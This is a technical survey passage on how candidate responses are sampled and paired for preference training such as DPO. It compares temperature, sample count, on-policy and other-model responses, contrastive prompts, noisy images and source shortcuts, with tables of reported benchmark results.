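*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied only the temperature. Gemma-2-9B-it wrote five responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, but a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, supplied the first four tokens of each response. The reward model ArmoRM scored the responses, and DPO treated the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

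The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares responses to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. This win rate is corrected for the judge's preference for long responses, as are all AlpacaEval 2 results below unless noted.

| Temperature | Reward margin | Consistency with policy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
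| 0.7 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6% |

A higher temperature widened the margin but left the average reward at about 0.150. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low temperature makes the responses too similar to learn from, while a high one moves them away from the policy. However, the win rates differ by less than two points, which is a small difference for a benchmark of this size.

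The second half of their explanation also depends on how they measure consistency. For a response of $L$ tokens, the measure is

$$w = \exp\Big(\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\sum_v\pi(v)^2}\Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's next-token distribution at each step. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the policy samples itself. In the earlier pencil example, where 408 has a probability of 84%, the denominator is about 0.73. Writing 408 therefore contributes a ratio of 1.16, and writing 398 contributes 0.16.

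Lowering the temperature raises this measure almost automatically, because the sampler picks likely tokens more often. But the policy's own distribution corresponds to temperature 1, so apart from the borrowed opening, samples drawn at 0.8 are closer to that distribution than samples drawn at 0.5. If the drop at 0.8 is real, the cause may be something other than distance from the policy's distribution, such as more slips in the chosen responses.

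Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue for low temperatures in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*. They draw an analogy with search engines, which learn more from rejecting a nearly relevant document (a *hard negative*) than from rejecting an obviously irrelevant one. They trained Mathstral-7B on GSM8K with DPO, always using a correct response as the chosen one. An unrelated text worked worst as the rejected response, followed by a response to a different math problem, a wrong answer sampled at temperature 1, and a wrong answer sampled at 0.7, which worked best.

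They then tried different temperatures on UltraFeedback, with two responses per prompt and three rounds of DPO. Lowering the temperature improved the models until it reached about 1 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and about 0.9 for Gemma-2-2B. Below those temperatures, the two responses were often nearly identical and performance fell. Harder negatives may not fully explain the improvement, since a lower temperature also tends to produce better chosen responses. The GSM8K experiment better isolates the effect of harder negatives because the chosen response was always correct.

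The best temperature probably depends on the number of samples, since ten responses are less likely than two to all be alike. When Jin and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt from Mistral-7B-Instruct, they chose a temperature of 0.8, the lowest of the five they tried. They also used different training objectives in that experiment, so the result is only weak evidence for this dependence.

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, tested much higher temperatures. They drew four responses per UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the model with DPO on the best and worst. They also tried explicitly asking the model for different responses, and mixing its responses with those of other models.

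| Source of training responses | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average of eight other benchmarks | Average reward of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.4% | 60.9 | |
| Temperature 1 | 26.9% | 60.2 | −9.4 |
| Temperature 2 | 26.8% | 59.4 | −10.6 |
| Temperature 3 | 26.2% | 58.8 | −10.8 |
| Request for different responses | 21.4% | 58.3 | −10.8 |
| Mixture with other models' responses | 29.4% | 63.1 | −3.4 |

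Asking for variety left the model worse on both measures than it was before training. Li and Khashabi inspected the responses and found that most were diverse but often of poor quality. The decline between temperatures 1 and 3 is surprisingly small. At temperature 3, a token a million times less likely than the best one becomes only a hundred times less likely, so one would expect a lot of gibberish.

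The mixture did best, but this is poor evidence that variety itself helps, because the mixture's responses also had a much higher average reward. Some of them came from stronger models, including GPT-4.

Temperatures between about 0.7 and 1 therefore look like a sensible default. None of these studies checked which errors the pairs corrected, so a higher temperature could still be worthwhile on prompts where the model nearly always makes the same mistake.

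### More samples for each prompt

Drawing more samples widens the reward margin without making each response more random. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap between the best and worst responses is about $2.3\sigma$ with five samples, $2.5\sigma$ with six and $5.5\sigma$ with 200. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 widened the margin by 9%, about as much as a sixth sample would have.

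But a wider margin isn't always better. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses to UltraFeedback prompts, sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and scored by ArmoRM. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those whose rewards were closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair. The table gives the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8% before training, and omits the three kinds of pair in which the chosen response was below average.

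| Rejected response | Chosen: $\mu$ | Chosen: $\mu+\sigma$ | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ | Chosen: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 37.7% | 39.2% | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 38.8% | 44.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 31.3% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 47.8% |
| $\mu$ | | 36.0% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | | | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | | | | 25.9% |

With the chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$, it made almost no difference for this model whether the rejected one was at $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$ or $\mu$, so Xiao and colleagues' emphasis on $\mu-2\sigma$ for the rejected response seems too specific here. The quality of the chosen response mattered much more. For the three kinds of pair in the table with a margin of $2\sigma$, win rates rise from 38.8% to 43.7% to 47.8% as both responses improve.

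The rejected response mattered mainly at the extremes. If it was nearly as good as the chosen one, the model learned little, and the training loss hardly fell. Using the worst response lowered the score by about five points compared with using one at $\mu-2\sigma$. The other three models that Xiao and colleagues tested also did best with a good chosen response. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, though, the choice of rejected response made more difference, and the worst one worked almost as well as one at $\mu-2\sigma$.

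It is less clear why the worst response does badly as the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues argue that a very large difference in reward saturates the DPO loss, leaving little to learn. But the rewards in that loss are $\beta$ times $\Delta(y)$, the change in a response's log-probability during training, not the reward model's scores. They start at zero for every pair, so a large gap in ArmoRM's scores doesn't saturate the loss at the start of training. More likely, the worst of 200 responses often has some unusual fault, such as breaking off halfway. The policy would quickly learn to avoid this fault but gain little, because it rarely makes that mistake. This fits the training loss, which fell lowest on the best-against-worst pairs, though nobody seems to have checked the responses themselves.

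As a practical remedy, Xiao and colleagues use the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. They describe the latter as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. Under a normal distribution, the worst of five would be closer to $\mu-\sigma$ on average, but judging by the table, the difference hardly matters. With this method, performance generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, with a slight drop after 100 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

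The improvement may not justify the extra sampling. With 400 samples per prompt, pairing the best response with one at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 45.2% for the ordinary method with five samples. Another group's published DPO run with five samples had already reached 48.2% from the same starting model, so differences in implementation may matter almost as much as an eightyfold increase in sampling.

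### How training narrows the samples

Preference training can itself reduce the variety available for the next round. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. More than 10% of the invented people were called Astrid. To measure variety after different kinds of training, they generated 10,000 responses and divided the number of distinct names by the number of responses in the correct format.

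| Training | Correct format | Distinct first names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.5% |
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | 99.3% | 23.0% |
| DPO on pairs from the current model | 99.99% | 11.6% |
| DivPO on pairs from the current model | 99.8% | 52.0% |

The untrained model produced about 1,390 distinct names in 4,551 usable responses (30.5%), and DPO on fixed pairs produced about 2,280 in 9,925 (23.0%). The fall in the percentage is misleading, because names repeat more often in a larger sample. DPO on the current model's own responses clearly reduced variety, producing only about 1,160 distinct names in 10,000 responses. This is an extreme case, because the training used a single prompt repeatedly.

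DivPO, the method that Lanchantin and colleagues propose, keeps the DPO loss but selects pairs differently:

1. Sample a pool of responses and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the responses with rewards near the top in one group and those near the bottom in another.
3. Choose the rarest response in the top group and reject the most common one in the bottom group.

A setting $\rho$ determines the size of the groups. If rewards run from 0.10 to 0.20 and $\rho$ is 30%, the top group contains all responses with rewards of at least 0.17, and the bottom group contains all those with rewards of at most 0.13. With $\rho=0$, the method is ordinary best-against-worst selection. Rarity can be measured by low probability under the model, by the use of infrequent words, or by another language model's judgment.

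On the task of listing words for a story, DivPO with $\rho=30\%$ produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. DivPO is well suited to prompts with many equally good answers. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only creative tasks, and they measured the variety of the trained model's output but did not test whether that output would make better preference pairs.

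Raising the temperature did not solve the problem with names, because quality fell sharply. Temperature changes every token choice at once, so it helps little once a model has become confident. Suppose a response requires 101 choices between two tokens, and the model gives the right token a probability of 99.9% at 100 of them but only 0.1% at the other. At temperature 1, the chance of a fully correct response is about 0.09%. A higher temperature makes that one choice more likely to be right but all the others more likely to be wrong. The chance peaks at only 0.37%, at a temperature of about 1.5, and falls to 0.14% at temperature 2.

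Training with GRPO can narrow the range of scores as well. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gave each response several scores instead of one. In a maze task, for instance, the four scores covered reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava, and the step limit ruled out reaching both the gold and the diamonds. The paper measured variety by summing the differences between two responses' scores and averaging over all pairs among 30 responses.

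GRPO reduced this measure from 0.905 to 0.003 for Qwen3-4B on the mazes, so almost all responses to a given maze received the same score. The average score of the best of three responses rose from 0.341 to 0.432, but drawing 30 responses didn't raise it further. The untrained model's best of 30 averaged 0.714. If training continued on these mazes, most groups would have zero advantage, even though better routes exist and the original model sometimes found them.

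Losing variety isn't always this harmful. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, GRPO reduced the measure of variety from 0.634 to 0.054 for Qwen3-1.7B, but the score of the best of 30 responses still rose from 0.423 to 0.728. Responses that the program can't read get zero on every score, so some of the untrained model's measured variety came from unreadable responses.

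Their own method, Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), has the model write three answers in one response and rewards the set $S$ as a whole:

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{y\in S}\, w\cdot r(y)\Big]$$

Here $r(y)$ is the list of scores for answer $y$, and $w$ is a random set of weights that sum to one. With two scores, a set with one answer scoring (1, 0) and another scoring (0, 1) gets 0.75 on average. A set that repeats one answer scoring (0.7, 0.7) gets only 0.7, although that answer is better than either of the others under equal weights.

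On MuSiQue, VPO raised the best-of-30 score to 0.832. Greater variety alone was not enough to reach this score. A version that also wrote three answers but always used the same weights had more varied scores than VPO (0.814 versus 0.587), but its best-of-30 score was only 0.633. On the mazes, VPO's best-of-30 score averaged 0.593, which was higher than GRPO's but not the untrained model's.

VPO did less well in the test closest to preference training, in which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with five ArmoRM scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. These scores mostly rose and fell together, so there were few trade-offs for different answers to cover. VPO's best of 50 responses scored 0.776, compared with 0.779 for GRPO, and its single responses scored 0.700, compared with 0.741.

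### The policy's own responses or better ones

When samples from the policy no longer provide a useful contrast, a developer can use responses from other sources. The main argument against this is that the training data may then have poor *coverage* of the responses the policy might write. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset compares only A with B. Likelihood displacement can then move probability from A and B to C, which may be worse than either.

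*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO on a fixed dataset needs very broad coverage to guarantee a good policy. Methods that sample from the current policy and penalise its distance from the reference model need coverage only of policies near that model. Song and colleagues therefore add such a penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, to DPO. In Li and Khashabi's tests on UltraFeedback, the penalty raised the win rate of a Tulu-3 model from 14.2% to 18.1% but made no difference for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

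Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, find that on-policy sampling helps most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses. They argue that as the policy moves towards those responses, new samples show its current mistakes, while training on a fixed dataset keeps correcting old ones.

The advantage of on-policy data depends on the task. Li and Khashabi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses and, separately, on UltraFeedback's responses from other models. Training on its own responses gave win rates 5.7 points higher on math prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. These categories are small subsets of AlpacaEval 2, so the exact figures are uncertain. Over the whole benchmark, the win rates were nearly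 equal, at 27.3% and 27.9%.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by Pan and colleagues, finds that improving the chosen responses consistently helps, while the quality of the rejected ones has a fairly limited effect. In this view, a larger contrast is useful mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response. Xiao and colleagues' table fits this well, except at the extremes. Similarly, when Li and Khashabi trained on part of UltraFeedback, keeping the pairs with the highest total reward generally worked better than keeping those with the largest margin, the least similar responses, or the responses most probable under the policy.

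The rejected response still has to be relevant, as Jin and colleagues' GSM8K experiment showed. How much the model has already learned also matters. Wang and colleagues found that a lightly trained Mistral model improved more from Qwen2.5-72B's responses than from its own, but Gemma-2-9B-it did better with its own responses (68.4% versus 65.8%).

Their compromise was to borrow the opening from another model, as described earlier, and let the policy finish the response. With Gemma-2-9B-it as the policy, four tokens from Qwen2.5-72B raised the average reward of the candidates from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 of responses written entirely by the larger model. Consistency with the policy barely changed, and the win rate rose to 71.9%. Part of that gain may come from the lower temperature used with the borrowed openings. The win rate was 70.6% when the temperature was 0.8, the same as for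 the ordinary samples.

One of their examples shows how so few tokens can matter. When a prompt asked for a specific event, the policy refused. When the response had to begin with "A few years ago", the policy described an event in detail, and the reward model scored that response higher. Many more samples at a moderate temperature might have produced only refusals, because the first few words determine whether the policy refuses.

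## Candidates from altered prompts and from other models

Developers can also add an instruction to the prompt, corrupt an image, or have another model write the whole response. These methods change candidates more than a borrowed opening does, and they change many properties at once. If developers also label responses as chosen or rejected based on how they were produced, the policy can take a *source shortcut*, imitating one source and avoiding the other without learning what the developers wanted.

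### How a source shortcut works

Suppose a large model writes every chosen response to a set of arithmetic questions, and the policy writes every rejected one. The large model is right 90% of the time and the policy 50%. The large model begins 95% of its responses by restating the question, compared with 5% for the policy.

In the linearised feature model described earlier, the first DPO update is proportional to the average difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses. The difference is 0.4 for the feature representing a right answer and 0.9 for the feature representing restating the question, so this update favours restating the question more than twice as strongly as answering it correctly.

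The loss can then fall almost to zero while the model still makes mistakes. If restating the question alone gives a margin of 4, the pair's weight in the DPO update falls from 0.5 to $\sigma(-4)$, or about 0.018. The model then learns about correctness from that pair at about 1/28 of the initial rate.

A judge can reduce the problem. The table assumes a judge that picks the right response when only one is right, and picks at random otherwise.

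| How the pair arises | Difference in correctness | Difference in restating |
|---|---|---|
| Large model always chosen, policy always rejected | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| One response from each, judge chooses | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Two responses from the policy, judge chooses | 0.50 | 0 |

Pairing two samples from the policy avoids the shortcut without losing any of the signal about correctness. But if the policy were right only 1% of the time, the difference in correctness would fall to about 0.02 for two of its own samples but stay near 0.9 for mixed pairs. Other sources are therefore most useful for systematic errors, where it may be worth accepting some risk of a shortcut.

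### Opposite instructions in the prompt

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had one model write both responses under opposite instructions. They placed a short description, such as "harmless" or "harmful", next to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and always labeled the response to the positive prompt as chosen. They then trained a preference model on these pairs and used its scores as the reward for training a policy with PPO.

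In one of their examples, a user wants to damage someone's reputation, and two ordinary samples from LLaMA-7B both offer help. The same model, acting as judge, still assigns one of them a 0.577 probability of being the better response. With contrasting prompts, one response warns against the plan and the other encourages it, so the pair differs on the error that both ordinary samples make.

The rejected response in this example is more enthusiastic than either ordinary sample, so it exaggerates the model's usual mistake. The exaggeration matters less with PPO than it would with DPO, because PPO uses the preference model to score responses that the policy writes without the added instruction.

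Because the prompt determines the label, any other effect of its wording also becomes part of the contrast. Yang and colleagues therefore advise making the two prompts as similar as possible, and suggest that this may often matter more than making the instructions strongly opposed.

They compared their method with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model labels two ordinary samples. Human raters compared the resulting policies, and the two scores in each comparison add up to 9. The policy was always LLaMA-7B, but a model with either 7 or 30 billion parameters produced the preference data.

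| Task | Data from the 7B model, RLCD vs RLAIF | Data from the 30B model, RLCD vs RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 vs 3.38 | 4.71 vs 4.29 |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 vs 3.12 | 4.51 vs 4.49 |
| Story outlines | 5.97 vs 3.03 | 4.76 vs 4.24 |

Most of the advantage disappeared with the larger model, which suggests that contrasting prompts helped largely by avoiding a weak judge's mistakes. Current models are far better judges than either of these models. The rejected responses also didn't always add much. With data from the 7B model, imitating the responses to the positive prompts did about as well on harmlessness (4.49 vs 4.51), though clearly worse on helpfulness (3.27 vs 5.73).

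The labels can also be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the response to the positive prompt isn't always better, because a model may misunderstand the instruction or write a poor response by chance. Its method still generates responses from contrasting prompts, but also uses those prompts to score each finished response.

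### Corrupted images

Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that aren't there. *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization* (2024) treats this as a conflict between an old preference (the bias from pretraining) and a new preference for what the image shows. Preference pairs can target this conflict if the rejected response follows the old preference.

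In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) generated such responses in two ways for the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5. Their method, POVID, always uses an existing correct answer as the chosen response. This avoids pairs of wrong responses, which they argue may not teach the model to match its answer to the image.

In the first stage, GPT-4V inserts plausible errors into 17,000 correct answers. For a picture of two men in a boat with a television, it adds fishing poles, which often appear with boats but are not in this picture. Most of the original wording remains, so the model being trained is less able to tell the two answers apart by their source than if they had been written independently. However, GPT-4V makes up the errors, so they may not match the ones that model would make.

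The second stage adds noise to the image to bring out LLaVA's own errors. In one example, the correct continuation of "There are a knife and" is "plate". With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more likely, probably because knives and forks often appear together in the training data. With more noise, the most likely word is "pixel". The amount of noise therefore determines whether the error resembles one the model might make on a clear image.

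POVID uses the same noisy image for the whole response, so this is held noise on the input. But it picks each rejected token given the preceding tokens of the correct answer, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones the way it would if the model wrote the response freely.

The loss also evaluates the rejected response with the noisy image and the chosen response with the clean one. Training makes "fork" less likely when the image is noisy, and this effect has to transfer to clean images. The earlier argument about shared errors assumes both responses have the same prompt, so it doesn't strictly apply here.

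Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.4% over other preference-tuning methods. This figure covers both stages, so it doesn't show how much the noisy images contributed. Their evidence that noise brings out the model's usual errors is also mostly indirect. A direct test would compare the objects LLaVA hallucinates for noisy images with those it hallucinates for clean ones.

### Sampling an intent before the response

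An altered input needn't determine the preference label. In *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes a short *intent*, such as keywords or a summary, and then a response to fit it. It usually samples the intent at a higher temperature than the response. Every candidate comes from the same procedure, so a model trained on the pairs can't learn to predict the label from a candidate's source.

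The intent stays in the context while the model writes, so one random choice can affect everything that follows, much as noise held fixed does. For reasoning tasks, the model writes a new intent before each step, so each choice has a less lasting effect.

With $i$ for the intent and $r$ for the response, the entropy of the responses is

$$H(r) = H(i) + H(r\mid i) - H(i\mid r)$$

The last term measures how uncertain you would still be about the intent after reading the response. A higher temperature for the intent increases the first term. A higher temperature for the response increases the second, but it also increases the last, because a very random response no longer follows its intent.

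Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made ten attempts at each of 182 programming problems. It solved 55 problems at least once with stated intents, compared with 48 with ordinary sampling. Stated intents lowered the success rate of single attempts from 18.7% to 16.5% and raised the number of problems with at least one wrong answer, not counting crashes or timeouts, from 161 to 175.

These counts limit how many groups of ten would be useful for training. With stated intents, between 48 and 55 problems must have had both a correct program and a wrong answer, compared with between 27 and 48 for ordinary sampling. Stated intents therefore produced at least as many of these mixed groups and probably more, although seven extra solved problems is a fairly small difference.

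The results on mathematics are less relevant to variety. Intents that summarized each step in one sentence raised pass@1 from 60.0% to 70.5% but pass@4 only from 71.3% to 73.5%. Pass@k was equally good when intents and steps were sampled at the same temperature, so writing an intent seems to have helped mainly by making the model work in smaller steps. One-word intents lowered pass@1 to 35.3%.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to imitate their own correct solutions. Intents led to higher accuracy at every size, but this training used no rejected responses. In a separate DPO experiment, they added intents to an existing preference dataset. At a given level of variety, the model earned higher rewards than one trained without intents, but five measures related to toxicity got significantly worse. Since the responses already existed, this experiment doesn't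 test intents as a source of preference pairs.

### Pairs of weak responses

A different model can supply errors and solutions that the policy rarely produces, and it need not be stronger. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than its own.

They first tested this on the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training.

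| Training | Headings after training |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three headings to two learned to write more than three, and eventually turned nearly every word into a heading. This shows how a preference for weak responses can improve a stronger model, but also that DPO can greatly exaggerate an incidental difference between two sources.

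In their main experiment, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs in which Qwen2.5-3B wrote the chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the rejected one. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's judgement.

But the weaker models weren't weaker at everything. Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 31.2% for the model in training. About a third of the average gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where style matters a lot. GSM8K with Llama responses is a cleaner example. The chosen responses came from a model that scored 75.7% and the rejected ones from a model that scored 44.4%, yet training raised accuracy from 76.0% to 81.5%.

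Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same series. The average score rose by 0.4 points, while reversing the labels lowered it by 0.7. Both changes are small, but their opposite directions suggest that it mattered which model's responses were preferred.

They explain the effect with a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines between the ideal weights and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels initially helps if

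$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e_0\cdot e_\Delta > 0$$

Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's normalised weights that is perpendicular to the ideal direction, which represents the student's errors. The vector $e_\Delta$ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the second term is close to zero. The better teacher can then help even if it is worse than the student.

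But language models trained on similar data often make similar errors. Suppose $\alpha_0=0.8$, $\alpha_c=0.5$ and $\alpha_r=0.3$, and the two teachers' errors are unrelated to each other. The first term is then 0.072. If the cosine between $e_0$ and $e_\Delta$ is more than about 0.12, the condition fails and training initially makes the student worse.

Geng and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations to test how large the difference in quality should be. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the paired models' average scores grew to about 0.55, then levelled off.

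Two combinations, both with chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model, made the student worse than it was before training. The rejected responses came from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models and were probably much better than the student's own. Both chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training, so the student may have learned to avoid good behaviour they shared.

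The source-based labels themselves did no clear harm. They agreed with GPT-4o's preferences on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs in the main experiment, and training with them gave an average of 63.4, compared with 62.9 for GPT-4o's labels. The results for safety training are much worse, which suggests that source shortcuts can be a serious problem.

### Safety training with several models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 prompts about safety. They then attacked the models with 100 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the highest harmfulness score. The table shows averages over the six models.

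| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Policy's own | 57% |
| A larger open model's | Policy's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 54% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 28% |
| Human label on existing pairs | Human label on existing pairs | 26% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 22% |
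| Best of the policy's own | Worst of the policy's own | 14% |

A reward model chose the best and worst responses. The first three rows, where the source alone determined the label, had by far the worst results. All the methods performed about equally well on five general benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

The training curves suggest that the policy learned a shortcut, telling responses apart by which model wrote them rather than by how safe they were. With GPT-4o's responses as chosen and the policy's own as rejected, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier could also separate the chosen and rejected responses almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues found that safety was best when the two were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that are very hard to separate may contain little information about safety.

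It is harder to tell which difference the models learned. In one case, the attack success rate was 51%. It fell only to 49% when the two sources had the same average length, rose to 60% when formatting marks were removed, and was 53% when the responses were matched for relevance to the prompt. Removing one obvious difference evidently leaves others that the models can learn.

The table also overstates the harm from mixing sources, because the first three rows were labelled differently from the last. GPT-4o's response isn't necessarily safer than the policy's, so some of those pairs may teach nothing about safety. The fairest comparison is between the eleven-model pool and the policy's own responses, since a reward model labelled both, and there the difference is 8 points rather than 40.

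Even that difference reverses under a cruder test that looks for stock refusal phrases, which gives an average attack success rate of 36% for the eleven-model pool and 54% for the policy's own responses. GPT-4o's scores are probably more reliable, since a response can be harmless without containing such a phrase.

Self-generated pairs aren't always safe either, as Razin and colleagues showed in their refusal experiment, but most of the pairs in that experiment contained two refusals. The models in *More is Less* had received only supervised training before DPO, so their pairs may more often have contrasted a safe response with a harmful one.

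### Rejected responses from smaller models

Most of these experiments change the chosen and rejected responses together. Cai's group changed only the source of the rejected responses, which gives much better evidence about whether those responses should come from the model being trained.

The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate correct GPT-4o programs for 75,752 problems, then trained with DPO on another 24,248 problems. The chosen response was a new correct GPT-4o program. The rejected response was a program that failed at least one test, taken from the student after the imitation stage, the original model of the same size, or a smaller model.

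The table shows how often sampled programs passed all the tests on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four attempts. The second column is for students that only continued to imitate the chosen programs.

| Student | Chosen programs only | Student's own rejects | Original same-size model's | Smaller Qwen models' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.6% | 57.4–58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 58.2% | 59.6% | 61.6–62.6% |
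| 32B | 64.5% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 64.7–65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.1% | 65.9% | 66.7–67.5% |

Every smaller Qwen model supplied better rejected responses than the student did. For the three smaller students, using their own mistakes as rejected responses was worse than using none. The smaller models also took 2 to 108 times less computation to generate the rejected responses than the original same-size model.

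The size of the advantage depends on the measure. When trained with its own rejects, the 7-billion-parameter student solved 69.9% of problems at least once in four attempts, nearly the same as the 70.5% it solved with rejects from the best smaller source. Its greedy responses were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% with the smaller source. So training on its own mistakes mainly made its random samples less reliable. Perhaps penalising programs that the student often writes spreads its probability over many alternatives, most of which aren't better.

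The advantage was smaller on MATH-500. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 83.2% with rejects from a 3-billion-parameter model and 81.3% with rejects from the original same-size model. But for the largest student, rejects from three of the four smaller Qwen models gave slightly worse results than its own rejects.

Cai and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter student on random mixtures of rejects from Llama-3.2-1B and the original same-size model. As the share from Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0% to 100%, the student's score on programming problems rose from 59.73% to 63.28%. Replacing the first quarter of the original rejects gave about half of the gain.

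They then tested which part of a rejected program was useful. In one condition, they paired each problem with a rejected program written for a different problem. In another, they also shuffled that program's tokens. They compared these with random text of the same length.

| Student | Random text | Shuffled tokens | Program for another problem | Program for the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
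| 7B | 57.4% | 57.9% | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.2% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

The differences are small, but shuffled code beat random text at every student size. A large part of the benefit therefore didn't come from rejecting a specific mistake on the problem. But for the largest student, matching the program to the problem added 1.2 points, about half of the gain over random text.

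It isn't clear why rejecting shuffled code helps. Cai and colleagues think useful rejected responses keep the general structure of the task but are fairly unlikely under the reference model. Some of the gain might also come from a harmless shortcut, in which the student learns to tell programs apart by their source. GPT-4o wrote every chosen program, so training the student away from other code might make its programs more like GPT-4o's in ways that also improve them.

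To test how likelihood affects the results, they generated eight candidate rejects per problem from each source and selected those that were less or more likely under the reference model. The selected programs had to pass the same fraction of tests and be similar in length. With rejects from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the less likely programs gave 63.1%, a random choice 62.4%, and the more likely ones 61.9%.

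But likelihood can't explain most of the difference between sources. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the least likely rejects from the original same-size model gave only 59.9%, while the most likely rejects from the 7-billion-parameter model gave 61.5%, even though the reference model assigned the 7-billion-parameter model's rejects considerably higher probability. Something else about the same-size model's mistakes must make them less useful.

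Likelihood displacement doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Rejects from the 3-billion-parameter model trained a better student than the student's own rejects did, yet the log-probability of the chosen programs fell more during that training, by 10.2 on average compared with 6.8.

These results seriously challenge the natural view that a model's own errors make the best rejected responses because they are the ones it has to unlearn. But the setting was unusual because a stronger teacher wrote every chosen response (DeepSeek-R1 in the mathematics experiments), and the students had just learned to imitate such responses. Their mistakes may therefore have been too similar to the chosen programs to provide much useful contrast.

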